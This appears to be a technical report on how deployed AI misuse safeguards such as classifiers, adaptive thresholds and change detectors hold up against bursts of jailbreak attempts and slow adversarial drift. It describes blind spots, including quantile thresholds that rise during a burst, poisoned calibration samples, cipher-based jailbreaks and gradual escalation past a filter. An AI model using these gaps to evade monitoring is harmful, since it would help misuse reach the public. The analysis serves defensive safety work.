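# How deployed AI safeguards hold up against short bursts of misuse and slow drift in use

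## What safeguards watch, and what counts as a burst or a drift

A safeguard is any measure that stops, detects or limits misuse of a deployed AI model. Companies that offer large models to the public, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, use safeguards to protect each model against serious misuse, such as writing malware, running fraud or planning a biological weapon. Much of this work goes into countering jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging a request so that a model answers when it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works for almost any harmful request, so people copy and share it.

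A burst is a rise in misuse that lasts hours or days and then ends. It can come from higher volume, a new technique, or both. Drift is a change in typical requests over weeks or months. It is harmless unless somebody steers it on purpose, which is called adversarial drift. Providers have to adjust their safeguards to drift, but they do so by looking at recent traffic, which includes whatever attackers sent.

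### The layers of a safeguard

No large provider relies on a single safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls the usual arrangement defence in depth and illustrates it with slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. The illustration doesn't show how quickly each layer acts or how often it changes. Some layers act within a second but change only a few times a year, while others act days late but can be changed overnight.

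Refusal training, the layer inside the model, uses feedback from human or AI raters to teach the model to decline harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes a refinement called safe-completion training, which rewards a safe answer rather than a correct guess about the user's intent. A model trained this way can explain a piece of biology in outline and leave out the detail that would make it usable as a weapon. Refusal takes effect immediately because it is the model's own response, but this layer is the slowest to change. Retraining a frontier model is expensive, and *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the safety training of deployed models is often months or more behind the latest jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a partial solution. The company trained its flagship model so that the refusal boundary can be shifted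 for users flagged as high risk, which changes the model's behaviour for one account without retraining.

Safeguard classifiers, which many papers call guardrails, are separate models that score a request to the main model or its answer for harmfulness. When the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange, flags it or escalates it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such classifiers as standard for frontier models, and notes that the ones that read text add delay and computation. Engineers can reduce this overhead in two main ways. They can use activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's internal activations instead of the text, and they can run checks in stages so that the check requiring the most computation runs only on doubtful cases. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines the two and reports a more than fortyfold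 reduction in computation compared with a single classifier that reads the whole exchange.

These classifiers act before or while the answer reaches the user. Providers replace them far more often than they retrain the main model, though not daily. Anthropic writes in its February 2026 Risk Report that it has changed its classifiers repeatedly, and that before a significant change it generally runs a dedicated bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the jailbreaks they find. In October 2026, Anthropic noted that its bounties on biological weapons between 20 April and 11 September had covered three generations of production classifiers, so a generation seems to last weeks or a few months. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates both the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours.

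Account-level checks combine evidence about one user over many requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists warnings and, in severe cases, account termination. Companies that build on OpenAI's models through its programming interface can attach an identifier to each end user. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that after a high-confidence violation OpenAI blocks that identifier from all future GPT-5 requests, and that the whole organization can lose access after repeated violations. A block takes effect from the next request, but the evidence for it may take many requests to build up. The page warns that the enforcement criteria may change with real-world use or new models, and gives no schedule. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Those bans also cover breaches of its commercial terms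 and of its rules on supported regions, so they are not a count of misuse.

Providers can also review logs after the answer has gone out. Nobody is waiting for the result, so they can use a slower and more accurate classifier. Anthropic made this argument in 2025, but by February 2026 it had de-emphasized offline monitoring in its chemical and biological safeguards because the results were not actionable enough. OpenAI has at least kept this layer. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) lists offline detection and threat disruption alongside refusals and classifiers. The difference matters for slow drift, since a pattern spread over two months may not be visible in any single request. For cyber misuse and for models that operate a computer, Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for patterns across an account, which can expose an influence operation whose messages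 each look innocent.

Human investigators are among the slower safeguards. At Anthropic, they compare spikes in account activity with typical use, check them against outside data, and follow hacker forums and social media. OpenAI runs a rapid-response programme around the clock. Investigators can change what they look for within a day, but Anthropic gives no figure for how long an investigation takes. In its later Risk Report, Anthropic concedes that jailbreaks found through bounties and outside testers took longer to fix than it had hoped.

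These safeguards don't cover all traffic. Anthropic exempts some vetted users from its blocking classifiers, including up to 10,000 exemptions for one life-sciences company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a gap that looks less deliberate, in which some contractor traffic ran without those classifiers for eleven months. A burst of misuse in uncovered traffic would pass through fewer layers of safeguards than the diagram suggests.

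### Four ways traffic can change

It helps to write the traffic at time *t* as a mixture:

$$p_t(x) = (1 - a_t)\,B_t(x) + a_t\,A_t(x)$$

Here $x$ is a request, $p_t(x)$ is how common that request is in all traffic, and $a_t$ is the share of requests that are attacks. $B_t$ describes the mix of harmless requests and $A_t$ the mix of attacks. Any of $a_t$, $B_t$ and $A_t$ can change, and $A_t$ can change suddenly or slowly, which gives four cases.

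Harmless requests drift when $B_t$ changes. Suppose a university term begins and, over a month, thousands of chemistry students start asking about reaction yields and toxic by-products. The traffic now contains many more harmless requests that resemble the ones a chemical-weapons classifier is meant to detect.

Known attacks rise in volume when $a_t$ increases and $A_t$ stays the same. For example, someone might post a video about an old jailbreak on a Friday, and by Sunday many thousands of people have pasted the same text. Piet and colleagues, who drew part of their data from a website where users voted for jailbreaks, describe this spread as discovery followed by adoption at scale.

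A jump in $A_t$ means a new technique has appeared. For example, a hobbyist might find that a request written in an invented cipher gets through, and tell five friends. These requests add little volume, but they are unlike anything in the classifier's training data. If the trick spreads, $a_t$ rises too, and the provider faces both kinds of burst at once.

In the last case, an attacker moves $A_t$ slowly and on purpose. For example, a fraudster might ask the model for ordinary payment reminders in March, sterner ones in April, and messages in a bank's name by June. Each week's requests stay close to what the safeguard let through the week before. Piet and colleagues built their dataset around the other three cases and assume an attacker who does not know about the detector or does not adapt to it, so we cannot draw conclusions about this case from their results.

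A provider sees only the sum, $p_t$, because requests arrive without labels, and different causes can produce similar changes in the total. Suppose one in ten thousand requests to a service is an attack. If attacks rise tenfold overnight, the mix of traffic changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A new school term might change it by two points, so a provider that watches only the overall mix of topics will mostly see harmless drift.

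Piet and colleagues assume that the label of a given prompt never changes, even though the mix of prompts does. That seems reasonable for a jailbreak with a harmful question attached, but less so for a dual-use question, such as how a certain worm spread between computers, which a student and a criminal might both type word for word. Such a prompt belongs to both $A_t$ and $B_t$. Other things equal, the probability that it comes from an attacker rises with $a_t$, so the same prompt is more suspicious during a burst than it was the day before.

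### The two error rates

A safeguard's false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful requests it misses. Raising the threshold for flagging a request lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate.

Both have to be very small, and for the false positive rate the reason is arithmetic. Piet and colleagues report that PromptGuard, a ready-made jailbreak classifier, missed 13.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. Their dataset holds 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, so about one item in six is an attack, and in such a mix roughly 95 of every 100 flags would be right. Now put the same classifier in front of a million requests of which 100 are attacks. It catches about 87 of them and flags 9,999 harmless requests, which leaves fewer than one correct flag in a hundred. In general,

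$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{a\,(1-\text{FNR})}{a\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-a)\,\text{FPR}}$$

where FPR and FNR are the two error rates. For half the flags to be right, the false positive rate has to be about as small as the share of attacks itself, here around one in ten thousand. How much this hurts depends on what a flag does. If it only sends the request to a second, slower check, a provider can live with many false flags; if it blocks the answer or pauses a long task, users notice. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks might stop legitimate work, including work that seems to have little to do with cybersecurity.

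The false negative rate must be small because attackers try again. With a rate of 4% and independent attempts, someone who tries twenty times has a better than even chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are worse because they are not independent. Once a universal jailbreak works, the attacker reuses it, and the false negative rate for that person is close to 100% even if the average is low. In one of its tests, OpenAI therefore gives the model credit only if it withstands all *n* attacks.

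These rates are averages over particular traffic, measured at a particular time. Harmless drift can raise the false positive rate of an unchanged classifier. A new attack technique can raise the false negative rate overnight, and a patient attacker can raise it over months. A surge of known attacks changes neither rate, but the number of misses grows in proportion to the number of attempts. A provider whose reports show only error rates would not see that increase.

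### Two neighbouring problems

A conversation that turns harmful step by step is neither a burst nor a drift, though people sometimes confuse them. A user may begin with innocent questions and arrive, twenty messages later, at something the model should have refused. That problem concerns how much of a conversation a safeguard reads before it judges, and it would exist even if overall traffic never changed. Piet and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope. This report does cover campaigns, which are sets of misuse attempts with a common aim, a start and an end, such as a harmful project split across many sessions or accounts. OpenAI's threat model for Astra assesses cyber risk at the campaign level because a user can combine steps that are each permissible into a harmful whole.

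The model's own behaviour is also a separate subject. A new version may answer differently, or an AI agent may take actions that nobody authorized. OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model as two pathways to harm, and has a separate monitoring system for the second. This report is about what people send and how safeguards cope when it changes.

### The central question

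Whether a short burst is dangerous depends on the kind of harm. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries less about jailbreaks that work only briefly, though it says it cannot be confident about this. Cyberattacks can take less time. In a laboratory test by OpenAI, Astra built a working attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours, so an attacker with that kind of access would not need a jailbreak to last for weeks.

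A provider cannot just wait for a burst of misuse to pass, and it cannot leave its safeguards unchanged either. A fixed detector goes out of date. The one that Piet and colleagues trained on the first month of their data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. But if a provider recalculates its thresholds or retrains its classifiers on recent traffic, that traffic includes recent attacks, and enough of them, or the right kind, can make the safeguards treat an attack as normal. The question is whether safeguards adjusted to slow change still hold when misuse rises within hours or days, and whether safeguards built for sudden attacks miss slow ones or mistake harmless change for an attack.

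## Thresholds on single requests, fixed and adaptive

In most blocking decisions, a safeguard classifier gives a request a score $s(x)$, and the system flags the request if the score is above a threshold $\tau$. Training fixes how the classifier ranks requests, so moving the threshold only changes how far down that ranking the system flags. A provider can move the threshold in seconds without retraining, so it is the natural part to adjust when traffic changes.

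### Calibrating a threshold

Engineers calibrate a threshold by running the classifier on held-out requests, which played no part in its training, and counting the errors. They need to do this because a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that a request has a 90% chance of being harmful. For example, to get a false positive rate of 0.1%, they might take 10,000 requests that reviewers confirmed as harmless, sort the scores, and set the threshold at the tenth highest.

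Conformal prediction, a family of methods that adds statistical guarantees to the scores of any model, turns this into an exact rule. Take $n$ harmless examples with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and a new request $x$, and compute

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The system flags $x$ if $p(x) \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the target false positive rate. The count in the numerator is the number of harmless examples that score at least as high as the new request, and the 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator counts the new request itself. If that request is harmless and comes from the same traffic as the examples (a condition statisticians call exchangeability), it is equally likely to land anywhere in the combined ranking, so the chance of a false flag is at most $\alpha$. Because $p(x)$ cannot fall below $1/(n+1)$, a system with a target of 0.1% would never flag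 anything if it had fewer than 999 examples.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on a collection of phishing, spam and legitimate email, which is quite different from chatbot misuse but raises the same problem. They first set thresholds the ordinary way, on mixed validation data, aiming to flag 1% of legitimate mail, but with Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier the system flagged 4%. The model returned only 11 different scores, so moving the threshold affected a large block of emails at once. Conformal calibration on 2,000 legitimate emails lowered the rate to 0.8%, but it also lowered detection from 93.8% to 87.5%. Calibration can correct the threshold but can't improve how the classifier ranks emails. With GPT-4o, detection dropped from 88.7% to 56.4%, and Bista and colleagues say they would reject that classifier for the job.

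### What a fixed threshold guarantees

A current example of one fixed, calibrated threshold comes from Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. Their monitor follows an answer while the model is still writing it. After each step a second model gives a safety score, where high means safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold $\lambda$. The same $\lambda$ applies to every step of every answer. They choose it from labelled examples as

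$$\hat\lambda = \max\left\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon\right\}$$

where $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share of safe examples on which the monitor would have raised an alarm and $\epsilon$ is the false alarm rate the provider will tolerate. The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that the provider might have collected, so an unlucky set can still produce a bad threshold. A stricter version replaces $\hat R$ with an upper confidence bound and holds for all but a chosen small fraction of calibration sets. It needs more examples and catches less.

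The false alarm rate stayed within these guarantees in all the experiments. On mathematics problems, the monitor caught wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than a more elaborate sequential test that caught somewhat more of them. How much harmful text the monitor caught depended on the scores. It caught nearly all the harmful text when the scores came from a classifier trained for the particular dataset. When the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard scored conversations in which testers had tried to provoke harmful answers, Schirmer and colleagues could not get the detection rate above 80%.

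Loose targets limit what a provider can take from this. In the comparison of different scoring signals, the lowest target was a 5% false-alarm rate, which would mean 50,000 false alarms a day if the model gave a million harmless answers daily. The guarantee also assumes that deployment traffic resembles the calibration set. Schirmer and colleagues show that the same method can instead cap the share of unsafe answers that the monitor misses, but that cap comes from a sample of known unsafe answers, which cannot include answers to new jailbreaks.

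Even when every assumption holds, a guarantee about rates provides little information about harm. For example, on a service with a million harmless requests a day, a fixed threshold might flag 0.1% of them, or 1,000 a day, and catch 95% of attacks.

| | Ordinary day | Burst of known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Attacks caught | 95 | 9,500 |
| Attacks missed | 5 | 500 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 |
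| Share of flags that are right | about 9% | about 90% |

During the burst, both of the classifier's error rates stay the same, but a hundred times as many attacks get through. A reviewer who opens ten flags could easily conclude that the classifier has improved, because about nine are attacks, compared with about one on the ordinary day. The share of correct flags is therefore a poor measure of a safeguard's performance unless somebody also tracks the number of flags, which rises from 1,095 to 10,500 in the table.

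### Repeated attempts

A single attacker can also create volume by trying again. If each attempt gets through with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.1\%$, this comes to 63% for a thousand attempts and above 99% for five thousand. A script can send that many requests in an afternoon if nothing limits the account.

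In practice, attempts differ in their chance of success. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the more general form $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$, with a separate $p_i$ for each request. Their $p_i$ is the probability that the model itself gives a harmful answer, but the same formula works for a classifier. They found that much of the risk usually comes from the few requests with the highest $p_i$, and that the highest $p_i$ grows predictably with the number of requests. From 900 requests they predicted the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. That is a wide margin, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to refusals. Still, the result explains why a test that finds no failures on a few hundred prompts is weak evidence about a service that receives millions.

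Dependence between attempts can raise or lower the 63%. Suppose one wording in a thousand always works and the rest never do. The average chance of success per attempt is still 0.1%, but somebody who tries all thousand wordings is certain to succeed. If a thousand people instead paste the same wording, chosen at random, there is a 0.1% chance that they all succeed and a 99.9% chance that none do. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, so the average doesn't show the difference. Real attackers also learn from each refusal, so their fiftieth attempt is usually better than their first.

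### Thresholds that follow the traffic

Harmless drift, such as the chemistry students' arrival at the start of term, can push up the false positive rate of a fixed threshold. The simplest adaptive threshold deals with this by keeping the share of flagged traffic constant:

$$\tau_t = \text{the } (1-r) \text{ quantile of recent scores}$$

With $r = 0.2\%$, the system flags any request that scores in the top 0.2% of recent requests. This quantile rule needs no labels and gives a review team a predictable amount of work. As long as attacks are much rarer than $r$, nearly all flags fall on harmless requests, so keeping the flagged share steady also keeps the false positive rate roughly steady.

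This rule fails during a burst. Suppose 10,000 attacks arrive among 1,010,000 requests, and the classifier ranks every attack above every harmless request. The rule flags 0.2% of requests, or 2,020. All of those are attacks, but the other 7,980 attacks, about 80%, pass. The day before, with only 100 attacks, the same rule caught them all and also flagged 1,900 harmless requests. If the provider had kept that day's threshold, it would have caught all 10,000 attacks and again flagged about 1,900 harmless requests. The attacks were missed because the rule treated the rise in high scores as a change in normal traffic and raised the threshold to keep the flag rate at 0.2%.

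That calculation assumes that the threshold reflects the current day's traffic. A longer window delays the failure. With the same perfect classifier and a window of the previous seven days, the threshold catches every attack for the first two days of the burst, because one day of heavy attacks still fits within a week's allowance of flags. About 31% of attacks pass on the third day and about 54% on the fourth. A longer window also slows recovery. If the burst stops after three days, its scores keep the threshold too high for six more days, which helps any other attackers during that time.

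Engineers can get the same effect without storing a window, by nudging the threshold after every request:

$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \eta\,(\text{flag}_t - r)$$

Here $\text{flag}_t$ is 1 if the system flagged the request and 0 if not, and $\eta$ is the step size. Each flagged request raises the threshold, and each request that passes lowers it slightly. These changes cancel out when the flagged share equals $r$. With $r = 0.2\%$, one flag moves the threshold about 500 times as far as one pass, so the threshold rises quickly during a burst and falls slowly afterwards.

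The step size $\eta$ determines how quickly the threshold moves. Suppose the threshold starts at 0.8, the attacks all score above 0.9, and they make up 1% of traffic, as before. With $\eta = 0.001$, the threshold passes 0.9 after roughly 10,000 to 13,000 requests, or about a quarter of an hour at a million requests a day. With $\eta = 0.00001$, it takes more than a day, so a burst that lasts an afternoon ends before the threshold has moved much. But at that step size, the threshold would take at least five days to fall from 0.9 back to 0.8, and benign drift in the scores would go uncorrected for about as long. No single value of $\eta$ suits both bursts and slow drift, because the rule responds to flags without any information on whether they were correct.

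### Recalculating from confirmed harmless traffic

One way to supply that information is to recalculate the threshold only from requests that somebody has confirmed as harmless. Ten thousand attacks then have no effect on it, because they never enter the sample. The method depends on how accurate the confirmation is. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured what happens when the supposedly clean sample contains some of the items it is meant to help detect. In tests on six image datasets with a target false positive rate of 1%, 1% contamination reduced detections by about 14% compared with a clean sample. The reduction was about 35% at 3% contamination and about half at 5%. The false positive rate also fell below target, to 0.4% in the worst case, so a provider that monitored only false positives would not have noticed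 the missed detections.

Deleting the highest scores from the sample, on the assumption that they are attacks, sets the threshold too low, because some of those scores belong to odd but harmless items. In the same tests, the false positive rate rose to between 1.7% and 3.6%. A provider would make a similar mistake if it counted every request that passed the safeguard as harmless. The sample would keep the attacks that the safeguard missed but lose the highest-scoring harmless requests, so each recalculation would lower the threshold a little further.

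Having people check only the highest scores works much better. Bashari and colleagues labelled the top 50 and removed only the confirmed outliers. This recovered all of the lost detection at 1% contamination and most of it at 3% and 5%, with the false positive rate still on target. In the burst above, labelling 50 requests from the full day's traffic would remove only 50 attacks and leave 9,950. But a random sample of 5,000 requests would contain only about 50 attacks, and the same number of labels could remove nearly all of them. The proof covers fewer labels than this and assumes that nobody shapes the attacks to get low scores.

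Clean samples also become outdated. If the harmless traffic has shifted since calibration by a total variation distance $d$ (the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of requests), the guaranteed limit on the false positive rate rises from $\alpha$ to $\alpha + d$. If a new school term changes the mix by two percentage points, a 0.1% false positive rate could, at worst, become 2.1%, raising the number of flags from 1,000 to 21,000 a day. The increase is usually smaller. When Bista and colleagues calibrated a classifier on one collection of legitimate email and tested it on another, it flagged 2.1% against a target of 1%. They recommend collecting a fresh harmless sample of at least 1,000 examples after every change to the classifier or its prompt.

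### Learning from errors instead of flags

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the idea of a small correction at every step but base it on errors. They designed the method for forecasts that come as a range, such as tomorrow's volatility of a share price, where an error means that the true value fell outside the range. For a safeguard, the matching error is a flag on a harmless request:

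$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

The system keeps the target $\alpha$ fixed but adjusts a working level $\alpha_t$, and sets its threshold at the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of harmless scores. In this version, only harmless requests count as steps, with $\text{err}_t = 1$ if the system flagged the request and 0 if it let the request through. Correctly flagging an attack does not change $\alpha_t$, so a burst of attacks does not raise the threshold.

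The method comes with an unusually strong guarantee. After $T$ steps, whatever the traffic has done, the average error rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1\} + \gamma}{T\gamma}$$

This bound holds even if an adversary picks every request. However, it applies only to a long-run average, and an hour of misuse barely changes an average over months. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this weaker than the usual conformal guarantee and places the method among those for arbitrary shifts, where stronger guarantees are not achievable.

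A larger step size $\gamma$ makes the threshold react faster but less stable, and this tradeoff is worse when the target is small. Gibbs and Candès used $\gamma = 0.005$ for forecasts with a 10% target. If a provider used that value with a false positive target of 0.1%, a single false positive would push $\alpha_t$ below zero. The threshold would then be infinite, and the safeguard would flag nothing until about 800 harmless requests had passed, although the false positive rate would still match the target over a long period. A step size of 0.00001 would prevent a single false positive from having this effect, but the bound would take around 100 million labelled requests to shrink to the size of the target. In theory, the best step size grows with the square root of how much the right level shifts from one update to the next, which nobody knows in advance.

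A follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022), runs several copies of the method with different step sizes and favours whichever has done best recently. Recent performance matters because an earlier scheme that weighted the whole history equally settled on a small step during slow drift and then reacted late to an abrupt change. A provider should expect the same sequence when a burst of misuse follows a quiet period. Other researchers have objected that the original method may reach the right average merely by swinging between too strict and too lenient. Gibbs and Candès report evidence that the new version does not do this.

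Adaptive thresholds depend on feedback. Gibbs and Candès (2021) used share prices and election counts as examples, where the true values are soon known and free to obtain, and left delayed answers as an open problem. A chatbot provider may never learn whether a request was harmful. *LiSA* (2026), a method for correcting safeguards after deployment, assumes that user reports are sparse and often wrong, because people disagree or report a preference as a safety problem. Reports are also skewed towards wrongly blocked requests, since a student whose chemistry question was blocked may complain but an attacker whose request got through will not.

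A provider can estimate how many attacks it misses by labelling a random share of the requests that passed. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) send every flagged item to an expert, plus 20% of the rest in their experiments, and count each miss in that sample five times to estimate the total. They then choose the threshold that flags as little as possible while keeping the miss rate below 5%. That threshold depends only on how attacks score, so unlike the quantile rule's threshold, it doesn't move when known attacks rise a hundredfold or when harmless use changes with the season.

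The difficulty is the amount of labelling required. In the running example, 20% of unflagged traffic is about 200,000 requests a day. The system also starts by flagging everything, and continues until experts have confirmed enough attacks to justify letting anything pass. In simulations, this took 1,770 items when 20% were the kind to be caught and 14,167 when 2.5% were. Both work out to about 350 confirmed cases. If the same held for a service with 100 attacks among a million requests a day, experts would have to read every request for three and a half days.

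When attacks change over time, there is another compromise, over how much history to use. Vishwakarma and colleagues estimate the miss rate from only the most recent confirmed cases. In their tests, a window of 5,000 cases detected the change early but never got close to the best threshold, while 10,000 was a reasonable middle. For a service with 100 attacks a day, 5,000 cases is at least fifty days of history. They also tried emptying the window and flagging everything once the system detects a change, which stops the misses immediately but sends all traffic to human reviewers. The later *ASAT* (2025) updates the scores along with the threshold, but its guarantees still hold only for traffic that stays the same, and it proposes a similar restart as future work.

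No threshold can separate some bursts of misuse from harmless requests. *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes an adaptive rule that selects chatbot answers for review as the questions switch abruptly between subjects. The rule kept the error rate it controls fairly steady through the switches, but with random scores it still chose the wrong answers to review, both before and after the switches. A jailbreak written in an invented cipher can cause much the same problem for a safeguard. If its requests score no higher than requests for a recipe or a cover letter, a threshold low enough to catch them will flag those harmless requests too, even if a provider lowers it by hand in an emergency.

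## Alarms on whole traffic: why short bursts and slow changes need different tests

A threshold applies to one request at a time, so it can't show that the number of suspicious requests has doubled since last week. To detect that, a provider needs a change detector, a statistical test that monitors a stream of measurements and raises an alarm when their distribution changes. The alarm prompts staff to investigate the traffic but doesn't block any requests.

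The measurements could be flags per hour, average classifier scores, or the error rate in a sample that people have labelled. Flag counts require no extra measurement because the safeguard already produces them, and attacks change them far more than they change the overall mix of topics. The service in the previous section receives a million harmless requests and 100 attacks a day, which produce 1,095 flags, or about 46 an hour. If flags arrive independently of each other, the hourly count has a standard deviation of about 7. A burst of 10,000 attacks in a day adds about 390 flags an hour, or nearly 60 standard deviations, so every detector below would catch it in the first hour.

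That leaves smaller bursts, slow rises, and attacks that produce no flags. A jailbreak written in an invented cipher may not change the flag count. To find it, a provider would have to run the same tests on another measurement, such as errors in a labelled sample.

### Four detectors

Let $x_t$ be the number of flags in hour $t$, minus the usual number for that hour of the week, divided by the standard deviation. If the same usual number were used for every hour, the detector would raise an alarm every Monday morning.

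The simplest detector, which Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s, raises an alarm when one measurement passes a limit:

$$x_t > L$$

A common choice is $L = 3$. Earlier hours play no part, so ten slightly high hours in a row count for nothing.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

It raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches $h$. Subtracting $k$ every hour pulls the sum back towards zero when traffic is normal, and the maximum stops it from going below zero, so a quiet month doesn't delay the alarm for a later attack. Engineers usually set $k$ to half the rise they want to catch.

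An exponentially weighted average gives recent hours more weight than old ones:

$$E_t = (1-\beta)\,E_{t-1} + \beta\,x_t$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is Shewhart's rule again, and with a small $\beta$ the average changes slowly. In normal traffic the average's standard deviation settles at $\sqrt{\beta/(2-\beta)}$, and engineers often set the limit at about three times that.

A finite moving average gives equal weight to the last $w$ hours and none to anything older:

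$$A_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} x_i$$

Its standard deviation in normal traffic is $1/\sqrt{w}$.

### A one-hour burst and a lasting rise

If misuse rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the example service gets about 7 extra flags an hour. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, and ignoring noise, the cumulative sum grows by 0.5 an hour and reaches the alarm threshold of 5 after 10 hours. If flags instead rise by four standard deviations for a single hour, the sum jumps to 3.5, then falls by 0.5 an hour and returns to zero seven hours later. Noise will sometimes push the sum over 5, but more often the burst passes without an alarm.

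A single-point limit of 3, by contrast, catches the one-hour burst 84% of the time, missing it only when the rest of that hour's count is well below average. But during the lasting rise, each hour has only a 2.3% chance of passing the limit, so the alarm takes about 44 hours on average.

The table also includes a burst of two standard deviations that lasts five hours. The limit for each average is three of that average's standard deviations. Only the row for the single-point limit accounts for noise. False alarm rates differ somewhat between rows.

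| Detector | Rise of 4 for one hour | Rise of 2 for five hours | Lasting rise of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point limit of 3 | caught 84% of the time | caught 58% of the time | 44 hours on average |
| Cumulative sum, $k=0.5$, $h=5$ | peaks at 3.5, no alarm | alarm in hour 4 | alarm in hour 10 |
| Weighted average, $\beta=0.1$, limit 0.69 | peaks at 0.4, no alarm | alarm in hour 5 | alarm in hour 12 |
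| Weighted average, $\beta=0.5$, limit 1.73 | alarm at once | alarm in hour 3 | levels off at 1, no alarm |
| Moving average, $w=5$, limit 1.34 | peaks at 0.8, no alarm | alarm in hour 4 | levels off at 1, no alarm |
| Moving average, $w=24$, limit 0.61 | peaks at 0.17, no alarm | peaks at 0.42, no alarm | alarm in hour 15 |

No row has an alarm in all three columns unless noise contributes. The obvious remedy is to run two detectors and respond to an alarm from either, but this causes more false alarms. In normal traffic, the single-point limit gives a false alarm about every 741 hours, or 31 days. By a standard approximation, the cumulative sum gives one about every 938 hours, or 39 days. Together they give one roughly every 414 hours, or 17 days.

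A provider can get most of that back by raising the single-point limit to 3.2 and $h$ to 5.5, which brings the pair back to about one false alarm every 750 hours. The lasting rise then takes 11 hours to detect instead of 10, and the single-point limit catches 79% of one-hour bursts instead of 84%. So for these two kinds of change, there is little reason to run only one detector.

Splitting the traffic by language or topic makes a burst in one of them stand out more, because it is compared with that stream's own counts, but it also produces more false alarms. A provider that ran the original pair of tests on 50 separate streams would get a false alarm about every eight hours.

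Small lasting rises remain hard for either detector to catch. A rise smaller than $k$ tends to pull the cumulative sum down, so only noise can set off the alarm. By the same approximation, a lasting rise of 0.5 takes 38 hours to detect on average, and a rise of 0.25 takes about 140.

### When a late alarm counts as a miss

For a lasting rise, it makes sense to judge a detector by its average delay. If the change begins after hour $\nu$ and the alarm comes at hour $T$, the aim is to make

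$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[\,T - \nu \mid T > \nu\,]$$

as small as possible, while keeping the average time to a false alarm above some minimum $\gamma$. In his version of this problem in 1971, Lorden also assumed the least favourable traffic before the change. Moustakides proved in 1986 that the cumulative sum solves that version exactly, provided one knows the distribution before and after the change.

Average delay is a poor guide for bursts. A detector that always takes ten hours will miss every five-hour burst. Another that takes one hour half the time and nineteen hours otherwise has the same average delay but catches half of them. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2023), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, therefore argue for a different aim when an alarm is useless after the event. If the burst lasts $N$ hours, the detector should maximize

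$$P_\nu(\,T \le \nu + N \mid T > \nu\,)$$

which is the probability of an alarm before the burst ends. Since nobody knows $N$ beforehand, they average this over the durations that seem plausible. Simply preparing for the worst case would not work, because the shortest possible burst is always the hardest to catch and would decide everything.

They also change how to count false alarms. They limit the chance of one in any stretch of $m$ hours, given that none has happened so far:

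$$\sup_{\ell \ge 0} P_\infty(\,T \le \ell + m \mid T > \ell\,) \le \alpha$$

Here $P_\infty$ is the probability when no change ever happens. This requirement is stricter than a long average time to a false alarm. A detector that stays silent for 1,000 hours and then raises an alarm almost every hour has an acceptable average time, but from week seven it would raise too many false alarms for the people on duty. For the detectors above, the two measures roughly agree. A single-point limit of 3 has about a 3% chance of a false alarm on any given day.

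How far a provider should accept this depends on what the alarm is for. Sokolov and colleagues mention water contamination as a case where it is still worth knowing about a change after it has ended. The same is partly true of misuse, because a late alarm can't undo a harmful answer but can still lead to account bans and provide training data for the next classifier. For an attack that does its damage within hours, though, a provider should judge the alarm by its probability of sounding in time, which an average delay can hide.

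### How the detectors compare on short bursts

Sokolov and colleagues derive three detectors from one principle, which is to find the burst that best explains the data and raise an alarm if that explanation is good enough. They measure how well a burst explains one observation by the log-likelihood ratio

$$\ell_i = \log\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

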